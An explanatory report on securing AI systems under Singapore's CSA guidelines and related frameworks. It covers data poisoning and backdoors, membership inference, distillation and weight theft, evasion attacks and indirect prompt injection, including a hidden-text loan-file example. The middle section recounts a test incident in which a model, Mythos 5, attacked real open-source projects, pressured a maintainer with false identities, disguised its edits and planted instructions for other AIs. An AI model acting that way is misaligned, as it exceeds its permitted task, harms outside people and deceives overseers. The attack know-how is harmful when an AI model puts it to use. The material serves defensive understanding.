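# Securing AI systems under national cybersecurity frameworks: Singapore's guidelines and their international counterparts

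## What it means to secure an AI system

AI security is the protection of an AI system's data, model and surrounding components against deliberate attack. The model is the trained component that turns an input into a prediction or text. The system also includes the data used to train the model, the software and cloud services that run it, the operators' instructions, logs and, increasingly, tools the model can use to act. All of this runs on ordinary computers and shares their weaknesses, from stolen passwords to compromised suppliers. AI systems also have their own weaknesses, because an attacker can corrupt what a model learns or exploit how it responds. These attacks are called adversarial machine learning.

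Governments have begun to extend their cybersecurity guidance to AI systems. In Singapore, the national cybersecurity authority, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), published *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) for "system owners", the organisations that adopt an AI system and are responsible for it. A Companion Guide of practical measures came out at the same time. In June 2026, CSA released *Securing Agentic AI*, a supplement on AI agents known as the Addendum. An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and acts through tools with limited human intervention.

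### One system, from first data to disposal

Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant that answers its staff's questions about loan files. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) divides the life of such a system into five stages: planning and design, development, deployment, operations and maintenance, and end of life. An attacker could have a different goal at each stage.

During planning, the bank decides what the assistant may see and do, and writes a risk assessment. That document would already be useful to an attacker because it lists where the bank thinks it is weak. CSA includes assessments among the assets an owner should track, along with models, data, prompts and logs.

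In development, the bank gathers old loan files and past questions with their answers, then uses them to further train a language model obtained from a supplier. Anyone with read access to this material can learn customers' incomes and debts. Write access also allows data poisoning, which means corrupting the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps by approving a kind of collateral the bank would normally refuse. Attackers can also get in through the supplier's model, because a model can, CSA warns, carry malware encoded in its parameters. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers the model learns in training. They are expensive to produce, but that is not the only reason to steal them. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, written by a volunteer community that produces security guidance, points out that an attacker with a copy of a model can prepare misleading inputs in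 private, so the bank would see nothing until one of them arrived.

At deployment, the assistant receives its standing instructions and access to tools that let it search the document store, open a customer's record and draft an email. The instructions reveal the bank's rules to anyone looking for a way round them, but the tool access is more valuable to an attacker. Someone who can steer the assistant does not need to steal an employee's password, because the assistant already has the permissions.

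Once the system is in operation, staff type customers' details into it all day. CSA suggests that owners log these inputs themselves, since outside providers may decline to do so for privacy reasons. The logs let the bank reconstruct an attack, but they also create a new store of sensitive information about who asked what about whom. Any document that staff upload could carry a prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads. Each time the bank retrains the model on newer files, the risks of the development stage return.

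When an AI system is retired, its weights, training data and backups remain on disk. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so a bank that deletes its loan files but keeps the model trained on them may still hold some of that data. CSA therefore asks for secure disposal of both the data and the model.

Security practitioners sort the possible damage under three properties that a system can lose:

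- **Confidentiality** means that only people entitled to information can get it. An outsider might feed a customer's details to the assistant, study the output and work out that this customer's file was in the training data. That is membership inference, and it exposes the data without any break-in at the database.
- **Integrity** means that data and behaviour stay as their owner intended. The poisoned assistant that approves bad collateral has lost it, although every program file on the server is unchanged.
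- **Availability** means that the system works when people need it. If an attacker floods the assistant's cloud service with requests, the loan desk stops, and so does anything else that depends on the assistant.

OWASP matches these properties to the attacker's goal, which is to disclose, deceive or disrupt. The match is inexact in one case, because an attacker can also manipulate a model's behaviour to make it useless, without wanting to deceive anyone.

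### Why learned behaviour resists patching

Suppose a tester at the bank finds that the assistant reveals a restricted file whenever a request claims to come from an auditor. In a conventional program, a developer would look for the missing permission check, add it, test it and release the new version. The check would then run every time, however the user worded the request.

A language model has no such line to correct, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together. The weights that produce the leak also produce the assistant's useful answers. The supplier can train the model on examples of refusal, which makes it less likely to comply with fake auditors. But this may do little about a request that claims to come from a regulator, or one written in Malay, and it can spoil answers that used to be right. Nobody can confirm the repair by reading the weights, so the bank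 can only test again, on a small sample of the inputs people might type.

CSA contrasts traditional software, which "relies on static rules and explicit programming", with AI, which learns. It concludes that owners should assess risks more often than they would for a conventional system. There is evidence that the difficulty persists even where developers have worked hardest on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, lists a February 2026 post in *Updates on AISI's work* on an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Jailbreaks are inputs that get round a model's safeguards.

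OWASP therefore recommends "zero model trust", which means assuming that someone can mislead the model or make it leak, and limiting the consequences. This includes not leaving access control to the model. At the bank, the document store would check the employee's own rights before releasing a file. This check is ordinary code that the bank can patch, and it would prevent someone who misled the assistant from getting files the employee is not allowed to see.

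### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and harm without an attacker

People often confuse AI security with general cyber defence and AI safety. AI security deals with attacks on an AI system, such as a bank's assistant. Attackers can also use AI against the bank, for instance to write malware or imitate a director's voice. This gives them better tools, but stopping them is still part of general cyber defence. AI safety deals with harm the assistant could cause through its own behaviour, whether or not anyone attacks it.

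CSA limits its Guidelines to "the cybersecurity risks to AI systems". They exclude AI safety, fairness and transparency, along with AI-enabled malware, disinformation and deepfake scams. They also exclude "cybersecurity risks introduced by AI systems", though CSA concedes that some of the recommended actions may overlap. In its response to CSA's consultation on the Addendum, the security company CrowdStrike (2025) asked the agency to place "security for AI" alongside "AI for security", the use of AI by defenders. The distinction is sensible, though CrowdStrike sells defensive tools and so has a commercial interest in it.

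Security failures can be hard to tell apart from failures of safety or quality. If a bank's chatbot, unprompted and not under attack, quotes a customer an interest rate that does not exist, the failure is one of safety or quality. But the bank sees only the wrong answer, and a poisoned model could give the same one. The distinction depends on the cause, which the owner may not learn for weeks. CSA allows for this by advising owners to monitor outputs for problems "whether caused by adversarial attacks or otherwise", and by counting malfunctioning chatbots among the incidents for which they should have a response plan.

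An agent hijacked by hidden text is easier to classify. A loan applicant submits a document containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, for the bank's agent to email other applicants' files to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack on the AI system, even though the applicant didn't break into anything and used the upload form as intended. OWASP names three conditions for such a leak: attacker-controlled text must reach the model, the model or a connected agent must have access to sensitive data, and it must have some way to send that data out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the leak, whether or not the model is good at detecting malicious instructions.

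Suppose an employee asks the agent to clear out duplicate files and it deletes the originals. Because no attacker was involved, the event falls outside the Guidelines under the 2024 scope clause, yet the Addendum counts it as a "rogue action". Including it makes the definitions less consistent, but there is a good practical reason to do so. A mistaken agent and a hijacked one use the same permissions to delete files, and narrower rights, human confirmation before irreversible actions, and backups limit the damage in both cases. Singapore's separate governance framework for AI agents tells organisations to weigh an agent's autonomy and the scope and reversibility of its actions before they deploy it, according to *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*, a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Those factors matter just as much when the agent has misunderstood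 an instruction.

A July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute, which uses simulated networks to measure how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, makes the distinction harder to draw. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave seven models a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and ran it 122 times. Staff had deliberately left the open internet available and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did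 so in one of 35.

In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created several false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to plant instructions where other people's AI systems might find and execute them. A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

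For the maintainer, the incident was a supply-chain attack, even though no human had ordered it. The planted instructions were attempted attacks on AI systems by another AI system. For the institute, it was a safety failure, because nobody had hijacked its agent. CSA's phrase about risks "introduced by AI systems" fits the case best, but its 2024 scope clause leaves such risks out.

The test's conditions make its results hard to generalise. Some task prompts were faulty, so the challenge appeared unsolvable within its proper limits, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Yet in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The model may also have taken its targets for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by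 replaying the evaluation in simulated form. In its written reasoning, the model often treated the targets as simulated, but on invalid grounds. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The badly configured test probably explains only part of the behaviour. How often agents would do this in ordinary use remains unknown.

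UK AISI took its remedies largely from security practice: finer control over network access, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and a requirement that staff justify internet access each time. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) gives the underlying principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. OWASP's zero model trust also assumes that models may not behave as expected, although OWASP had attackers in mind.

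### Guidance, codes, standards and law

The documents on how the bank should protect its assistant differ more in the consequences of ignoring them than in their advice.

*Guidance* is advice from an authority. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) encourages owners to consider its Guidelines but does not require them to. *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024), CSA's web page for the two documents, describes the Companion Guide as "not prescriptive". The bank may adopt some of the Companion Guide's measures and reject others without having to explain its choices.

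A *code of practice* sets out the conduct that a government or an industry expects, usually as numbered provisions specific enough for an organisation to check itself against. Most codes are voluntary. Some are backed by statute, in which case a court or regulator may take a breach into account even though the code itself creates no offence.

A *technical standard* comes from a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), after its members agree on the text. Its requirements are meant to be precise enough for an outside assessor to audit against. Using it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Much of the drafting begins outside these bodies. OWASP, for example, reports that it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on AI security, and 50 pages to the standards that will support the European Union's AI Act.

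In EU law, a *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support a particular piece of legislation. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may take another route, but it must then demonstrate compliance itself. A European standard that lacks either the request or the published reference gives no such presumption.

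A *law* creates a duty, with penalties or liability for those who fail to meet it. Legislators tend to phrase technical duties broadly, for example by requiring an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and leave the detail to standards.

A contract can also make guidelines binding. If the supplier of the bank's model agrees in a contract with the bank to follow CSA's Guidelines, it has an obligation to the bank, but not to CSA, to do so.

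## Attacks on training data, models and suppliers

Government guidance on AI security takes much of its vocabulary from a taxonomy that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes for voluntary use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge of the system, and by the stage at which the attack takes place. The goals largely match the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, although the taxonomy uses "privacy" for both the exposure of training data and the copying of a model. For generative AI there is a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting the model to produce something its owner has forbidden.

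Poisoning happens during training, while evasion, prompt injection and most attempts to extract information happen after deployment. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Someone who adds false loan files to a bank's training data, for instance, is attacking integrity at the training stage. This attacker needs write access to the data but may know nothing about the model.

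*ATLAS* (2026), a public database from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, instead groups attack techniques by the stage of an intrusion. Its 16 headings run roughly in the order of a break-in. The intruder studies the target, gets in, runs code, secures a foothold, moves to neighbouring systems, collects what is valuable, and then removes it or does damage. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, and draws on observed attacks and demonstrations by security teams.

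NIST's scheme treats poisoning training data as a way to make a model fail, while ATLAS also treats it as a way to keep a foothold, because an intruder who has corrupted the data can still influence the model after the victim has changed every password. NIST's scheme is better for deciding which access to deny, and ATLAS for working out what an intruder might do next. ATLAS also changes faster. MITRE (2026) moved it to monthly releases and reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project.

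### How poisoning works

The attacker and the victim each solve an optimisation problem, one inside the other. The victim chooses the weights that fit the training data best. The attacker chooses the data, knowing that the victim will do this:

$$\max_{P,\;|P|\le k} A(\theta_P) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D \cup P)$$

Here $D$ is the clean data and $P$ is the poison, limited to $k$ examples. $L$ is the model's error on the combined data, and $\theta_P$ is the set of weights that training produces. $A$ measures how well those weights serve the attacker. If the aim is to ruin the model, $A$ is its error on ordinary inputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For this attack, $A$ rises when the trigger produces the bad behaviour and falls when the model's behaviour changes on inputs without the trigger.

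Backdoors are hard to find because a backdoored model passes the same tests as a clean one. An attack that degrades the whole model, by contrast, lowers its measured accuracy, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. A backdoor's trigger can be a physical object. In one experiment they describe, researchers poisoned face-recognition systems so that sunglasses or earrings triggered errors.

Finding the most effective set of poisoned examples takes a lot of computation, because the attacker must retrain the model to test each candidate set. It also usually requires white-box knowledge of the model. Attackers can instead prepare the examples on a substitute model and hope they transfer to the target, or write them by hand. They may not even need to control the labels. For example, a malware author can submit a file to a threat-sharing service and let antivirus software label it.

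Few cases of data poisoning have been documented outside the laboratory, because poisoning requires some control over training. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within 24 hours of its release in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted variants of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify them. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could supply. A bank that retrains its assistant on uploaded documents and staff questions would face a similar risk.

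### A fixed number of documents

Researchers long measured poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) still did. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, large models are fairly safe, because an attacker would have to poison an enormous amount of text to reach even a small percentage.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The training data for each model contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document combined ordinary text with a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens (the word fragments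 that language models process). A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a success, and the poisoned models showed rises of more than 200.

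The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. At the study's standard ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the smallest model learned from 12 billion tokens and the largest from 260 billion:

- **600 million parameters:** 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the data
- **13 billion parameters:** 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the data

From the smallest model to the largest, the poisoned share of the training data fell about 22-fold, and the attack worked just as well. This is a serious problem for any guidance that sets a tolerable proportion of bad data, because such a limit allows more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. If a developer accepted a dataset once its filters suggested that less than 0.1% was suspect, that limit would let through about 7,100 documents of this length for the smallest model. For the largest, it would let through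 about 155,000, some 620 times as many as the attack needed.

Spot checks do little better. If all documents were about the same length, a random sample of 10,000 from the larger dataset would have a 1.6% chance of containing even one poisoned document. Vassilev and colleagues report that automated cleaning also works better when the poison makes up a relatively large fraction of the data. A more promising approach is to control where data comes from, by recording who supplied each source, restricting who can change it and checking that it hasn't changed since somebody vetted it. That is feasible for a bank's loan files but much harder for text from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

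The team taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. An attacker may need more documents to teach an agent to misuse a tool in one particular situation. The team did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and earlier research on this is inconclusive. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. However, the team did not optimise the poison, so a more skilled attacker might need less of it.

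The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when a bank would adapt a supplier's model. The researchers taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. The attacker must commit to the poison first, which gives defenders the advantage of inspecting the data and the trained model with methods the attacker did not anticipate.

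### What suppliers can pass on

Few organisations train a model from scratch. Most download one, add data that others have collected and run it with open-source libraries. An attacker who compromises any of these can reach many victims at once.

The most direct route of attack is a model file that contains a program. Some formats, such as Python's widely used pickle format, store an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and a computer that opens the file carries out those instructions. If an attacker has added malicious instructions, the computer runs them before anyone uses the model. Using formats that hold only numbers removes this danger, as does opening unfamiliar files on an isolated machine.

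A tampered model can also be harmful without containing any code, because its weights may hold a backdoor that fine-tuning will not necessarily remove. Vassilev and colleagues describe "latent" backdoors designed to survive when a customer retrains the model's last few layers on clean data. They also describe an attack that manipulates the random choices made during training so that the model performs worse on selected categories. They call robustness against poisoned models from suppliers "a critical open problem". Public datasets can be poisoned too.

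Libraries are a more familiar weakness. Last Week in AI (2026), a security digest, lists an attack on 30 April 2026 that compromised two versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. Code in such a library runs with access to the training data, the weights and often the passwords for cloud services. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports security specialists' ratings of how feasible various attacks would be for different attackers. The specialists gave software supply-chain attacks high feasibility scores even for amateurs with $1,000 to spend. They rated hardware attacks much harder for poorly resourced attackers, because these need physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

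Guidance commonly recommends two remedies. A software bill of materials is a list of a system's components, with their versions and suppliers, and an AI version adds models and datasets. A digital signature lets the recipient check that a file is exactly the one that the holder of a particular cryptographic key approved. They catch different problems:

| What has gone wrong | Bill of materials | Signature |
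|---|---|---|
| A library version turns out to be malicious | Shows which systems use it | Passes if the publisher signed that version |
| Someone replaces a model file on a download site | Misses it, unless the list includes a digital fingerprint of the file | Detects it |
| The supplier trained the model on poisoned data | May name the dataset, which helps once somebody finds the poison | Passes |
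| An attacker steals the supplier's signing key | Misses it | Passes until the supplier cancels the key |

Neither a bill of materials nor a signature tests how a model behaves. If a supplier unknowingly trains a model on 250 documents poisoned to create a backdoor, it can list every source accurately and sign the finished model, which will still contain the backdoor. A bill of materials is most useful after someone discovers a problem, when a bank using the model needs to know within hours whether it is affected. The bill's accuracy depends on the supplier's knowledge and honesty. Signed records of how a component was built can also reveal an unapproved step, but they cannot show that the approved data was clean.

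### Membership inference as a statistical test

Membership inference can reveal sensitive information just by showing that a person's record was in the training data. If the bank trained a model only on customers who had defaulted, anyone who could show that a neighbour's record was in the training data would learn that the neighbour had defaulted.

Membership inference attacks rely on models making smaller errors on examples they have already seen. The simplest version guesses that any record with an error below a set threshold was in the training data. In a more careful version, called LiRA, the attacker trains several models on similar data, some with the target record and some without it, and notes how each group scores on that record. The attacker then judges which group the model under attack resembles more.

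In an invented example, models trained without the record have an average error of 2.0 on it, and models trained with it average 1.2. Errors in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. The attacker answers "member" whenever the error is 1.3 or less. This catches about 60% of true members and wrongly flags about 4% of non-members.

The usefulness of that test depends on whom the attacker applies it to. If the same figures hold for everyone, then among 1,000 people of whom 100 were in the training data, the test flags 60 members and 36 others, so about 62% of the flags are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 were members, it flags 6 of them and about 40 others, so most of the flags are wrong. The attack is therefore more dangerous when the attacker has already narrowed down the candidates. Vassilev and colleagues note that most published attacks are on classifiers, so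 the reported success rates may not carry over to a language model.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, usually by adding random noise during training. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. The basic form of differential privacy guarantees that the attacker's rate of correct detections is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false alarm rate. With ε = 1 and a false alarm rate of 4%, the attacker could detect no more than about 11% of members, compared with 60% above.

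A smaller ε reduces accuracy, so organisations are tempted to choose a large one. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release. At that value, the formula gives a ceiling far above 100%, so it guarantees no protection in this example. Actual protection may be much better than the worst case, but an organisation has to measure it. One method is to plant artificial records in the training data and see whether an attack can detect them. A bank whose supplier advertises differential privacy should therefore ask for the value of ε and the test results.

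### Copying a model through its public interface

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Recovering the exact weights this way is generally impossible, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, and in the worst case even building an exactly equivalent model takes an impractical amount of computing. A commercial rival can do without an exact copy by collecting a strong model's answers and training its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Developers also routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

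The NIST taxonomy treats extraction mainly as preparation for other attacks, but in the cases American developers reported in 2026, the goal was to copy the model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

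In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the earlier three. The advisory describes billions of tokens taken since at least late 2024 through cloud providers, resellers and proxy services known as "transfer stations". When a developer blocked one route, the software switched to another. The figures may still be growing. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News, gives 151 million exchanges for a single campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

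These numbers measure queries, not how much the copied answers improved the rival models. The agencies call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify its role in China's wider AI sector. The accusers also have commercial or national interests in the dispute, and Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Using fraudulent accounts is more clearly wrong, because it breaches the terms of service whether or not distillation itself is acceptable.

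Providers usually defend against model copying by limiting each customer's queries and looking for suspicious patterns. Attackers can get around the limits by spreading their queries over thousands of accounts, which also makes the patterns harder to detect. Differential privacy does not help because it protects individual training records, not the model's general ability. A copier may not need to query the model at all. Martindale (2026) explains in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that developers may be able to stop direct attacks but find it much harder to prevent rivals from buying other people's conversations with a model.

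### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, not the imitation that distillation produces, and can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 specialists about how to prevent such theft and proposed five security levels, each corresponding to a class of attacker with a rough budget for a single operation.

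| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Approximate resources | Typical new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted weights kept only on servers; hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few ways to reach the weights; programme against insider threats |
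| SL4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Complete network isolation outside production; eight independent layers of security |

The levels are cumulative, but RAND's claims are weaker for the higher ones. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most of them. The step from SL2 to SL3 is important in practice because SL2 does not cover insiders, so an organisation that fully follows ordinary good practice can still be vulnerable to one disgruntled engineer.

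Limiting the rate of outgoing data makes the largest models slow to steal, because they can take up terabytes. If hardware allowed only one megabyte per second to leave the store, two terabytes would take 23 days to extract, which would give the security team time to notice. The model's text answers need far less capacity. RAND's specialists disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, and others considered it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They largely agreed on security levels SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. One view was that SL3 would suffice against everyone, and another was that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

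RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, kept the five levels and the same classes of attacker, and still expected the highest levels to need government support in some respects. They cautioned that the lists of measures are benchmarks, not a complete standard, so implementing every measure listed for SL3 does not prove that an organisation would withstand an SL3 attacker.

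Their main addition concerns the techniques and know-how behind a model, which they call algorithmic insights. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a stolen idea can be very valuable. An idea is also far easier to take than a file of several terabytes, because an employee can pass it on in conversation, which limits on network traffic cannot prevent. The specialists they consulted considered the most serious threat to be human intelligence gathering, which includes bribery, planted job candidates and careless conversation. Their central recommendation is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it, though they acknowledge that this slows research and makes collaboration harder.

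## Attacks through a model's inputs

An attacker can choose a model's inputs without being able to change its training data or steal its weights. Spam filters, public chatbots and loan departments accept material from strangers, so these attacks often require no special access.

### Evasion

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attacker leaves the weights $\theta$ alone and looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the model's error most, within a budget $\varepsilon$:

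$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The size of the change, $\|\delta\|$, is often measured as the largest change to any single feature of the input. The budget represents the attacker's constraints. For example, an altered photograph may have to look normal to a person, and altered malware still has to run.

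Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a classifier that uses two features, both scaled from 0 to 1. The first, $x_1$, is the share of the applicant's figures that conflict with other records. The second, $x_2$, reflects how long the applicant has held an account. The classifier computes $s = 2x_1 - x_2$ and flags the application as fraudulent if $s$ is above zero.

A fraudulent application with $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.6$ scores 0.2, so the classifier catches it. If the fraudster can shift each feature by up to 0.1, lowering $x_1$ to 0.3 takes 0.2 off the score, and raising $x_2$ to 0.7 takes off another 0.1. The new score is −0.1, so the application passes. The standard logistic loss, which is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ for a fraudulent application, rises from 0.60 to 0.74. No change within these limits raises the loss more.

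The best attack on any linear classifier moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights (here 0.1 × 3 = 0.3). That sum can be very large when there are many features. If an image has 150,000 pixel values, each with a weight of only 0.001, changing every value by 0.01 shifts the score by 1.5, although a person would probably see no difference.

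Deep networks have no such simple formula. The attacker instead computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature would affect the output, uses it to change the input slightly, and repeats the process. An attacker who cannot see the weights can estimate the gradient from many queries or, as with poisoning, work on a substitute model.

### Training against evasion

The main defence, adversarial training, sets a minimisation against the attacker's maximisation:

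$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

At each training step, the developer searches for the most damaging change to each example, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered version. If the search takes ten gradient calculations, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

Adversarial training also tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose honest applicants average 0.6 on the account feature and fraudulent ones 0.5. The feature is weak but useful evidence. A fraudster who can shift it by 0.1 can erase the difference, so adversarial training teaches the classifier to give it little weight. The bank then makes more mistakes about applicants who haven't manipulated anything.

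The resulting protection covers only the kinds of attack used in training. A classifier trained with a budget of 0.1 may fail at 0.2, and one trained against faint noise may fail when someone puts a sticker on a road sign. In deep networks, the search for the worst change is also approximate, so a better search may find inputs that the training missed. Certified defences can prove that no change within $\varepsilon$ alters a given answer, but they depend on choosing the right $\varepsilon$ and usually reduce accuracy more.

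### Instructions and data in one stream

Attacks on language models can be cruder, because an attacker can often just write what the model should do. When an employee asks the bank's assistant about a loan file, the application joins the bank's standing instructions, the employee's question and the text of the file into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Markers usually show where each part begins, and developers train models to give their instructions priority over anything in a document. But this priority is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the model enforces it. A line in the loan file telling the assistant to recommend approval affects the output through the same computation as the bank's instructions.

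In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system, perhaps to make the assistant reveal its standing instructions. In indirect prompt injection, such as the loan applicant's white-on-white text, the user is a victim and may never see the instructions. Jailbreaking targets the model's own safeguards, such as its refusal to help write malware. The attacker is usually the user, and there may be no application instructions to override.

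Writers do not always distinguish between these terms. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), for example, classifies "DAN", a role-play that got ChatGPT past its content filters, as prompt injection. The distinction still helps defenders, because screening what users type does nothing about instructions in a document they upload.

A jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 model prompted US export controls, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This is a large improvement against that technique, but a 1% failure rate would still let through about ten attempts in a thousand, and the figure does not cover undiscovered techniques.

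Training a language model on examples of prompt injection has a similar weakness to adversarial training against evasion. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack thousands of times, so its size is a poor measure of how much the model can learn from it.

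### Why prompt injection may be permanent

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will execute it. Programmers have known how to prevent this for years, and many assume that prompt injection will yield to a similar fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, published a rebuttal in December 2025. The argument, by David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, runs as follows:

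1. SQL injection occurs when a system handles data as if it were an instruction.
2. A database processes data and instructions differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. In a "parameterised query", the programmer fixes the command and supplies the visitor's text separately as a value. The database then never interprets that text as a command, whatever it contains.
3. A language model has no inherent separation between the two. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.
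4. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to favour genuine instructions, or mark which text is data. All these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so they reduce the risk without removing it.
5. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

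David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can normally fix this flaw, but David C argues that they cannot fix it in a language model.

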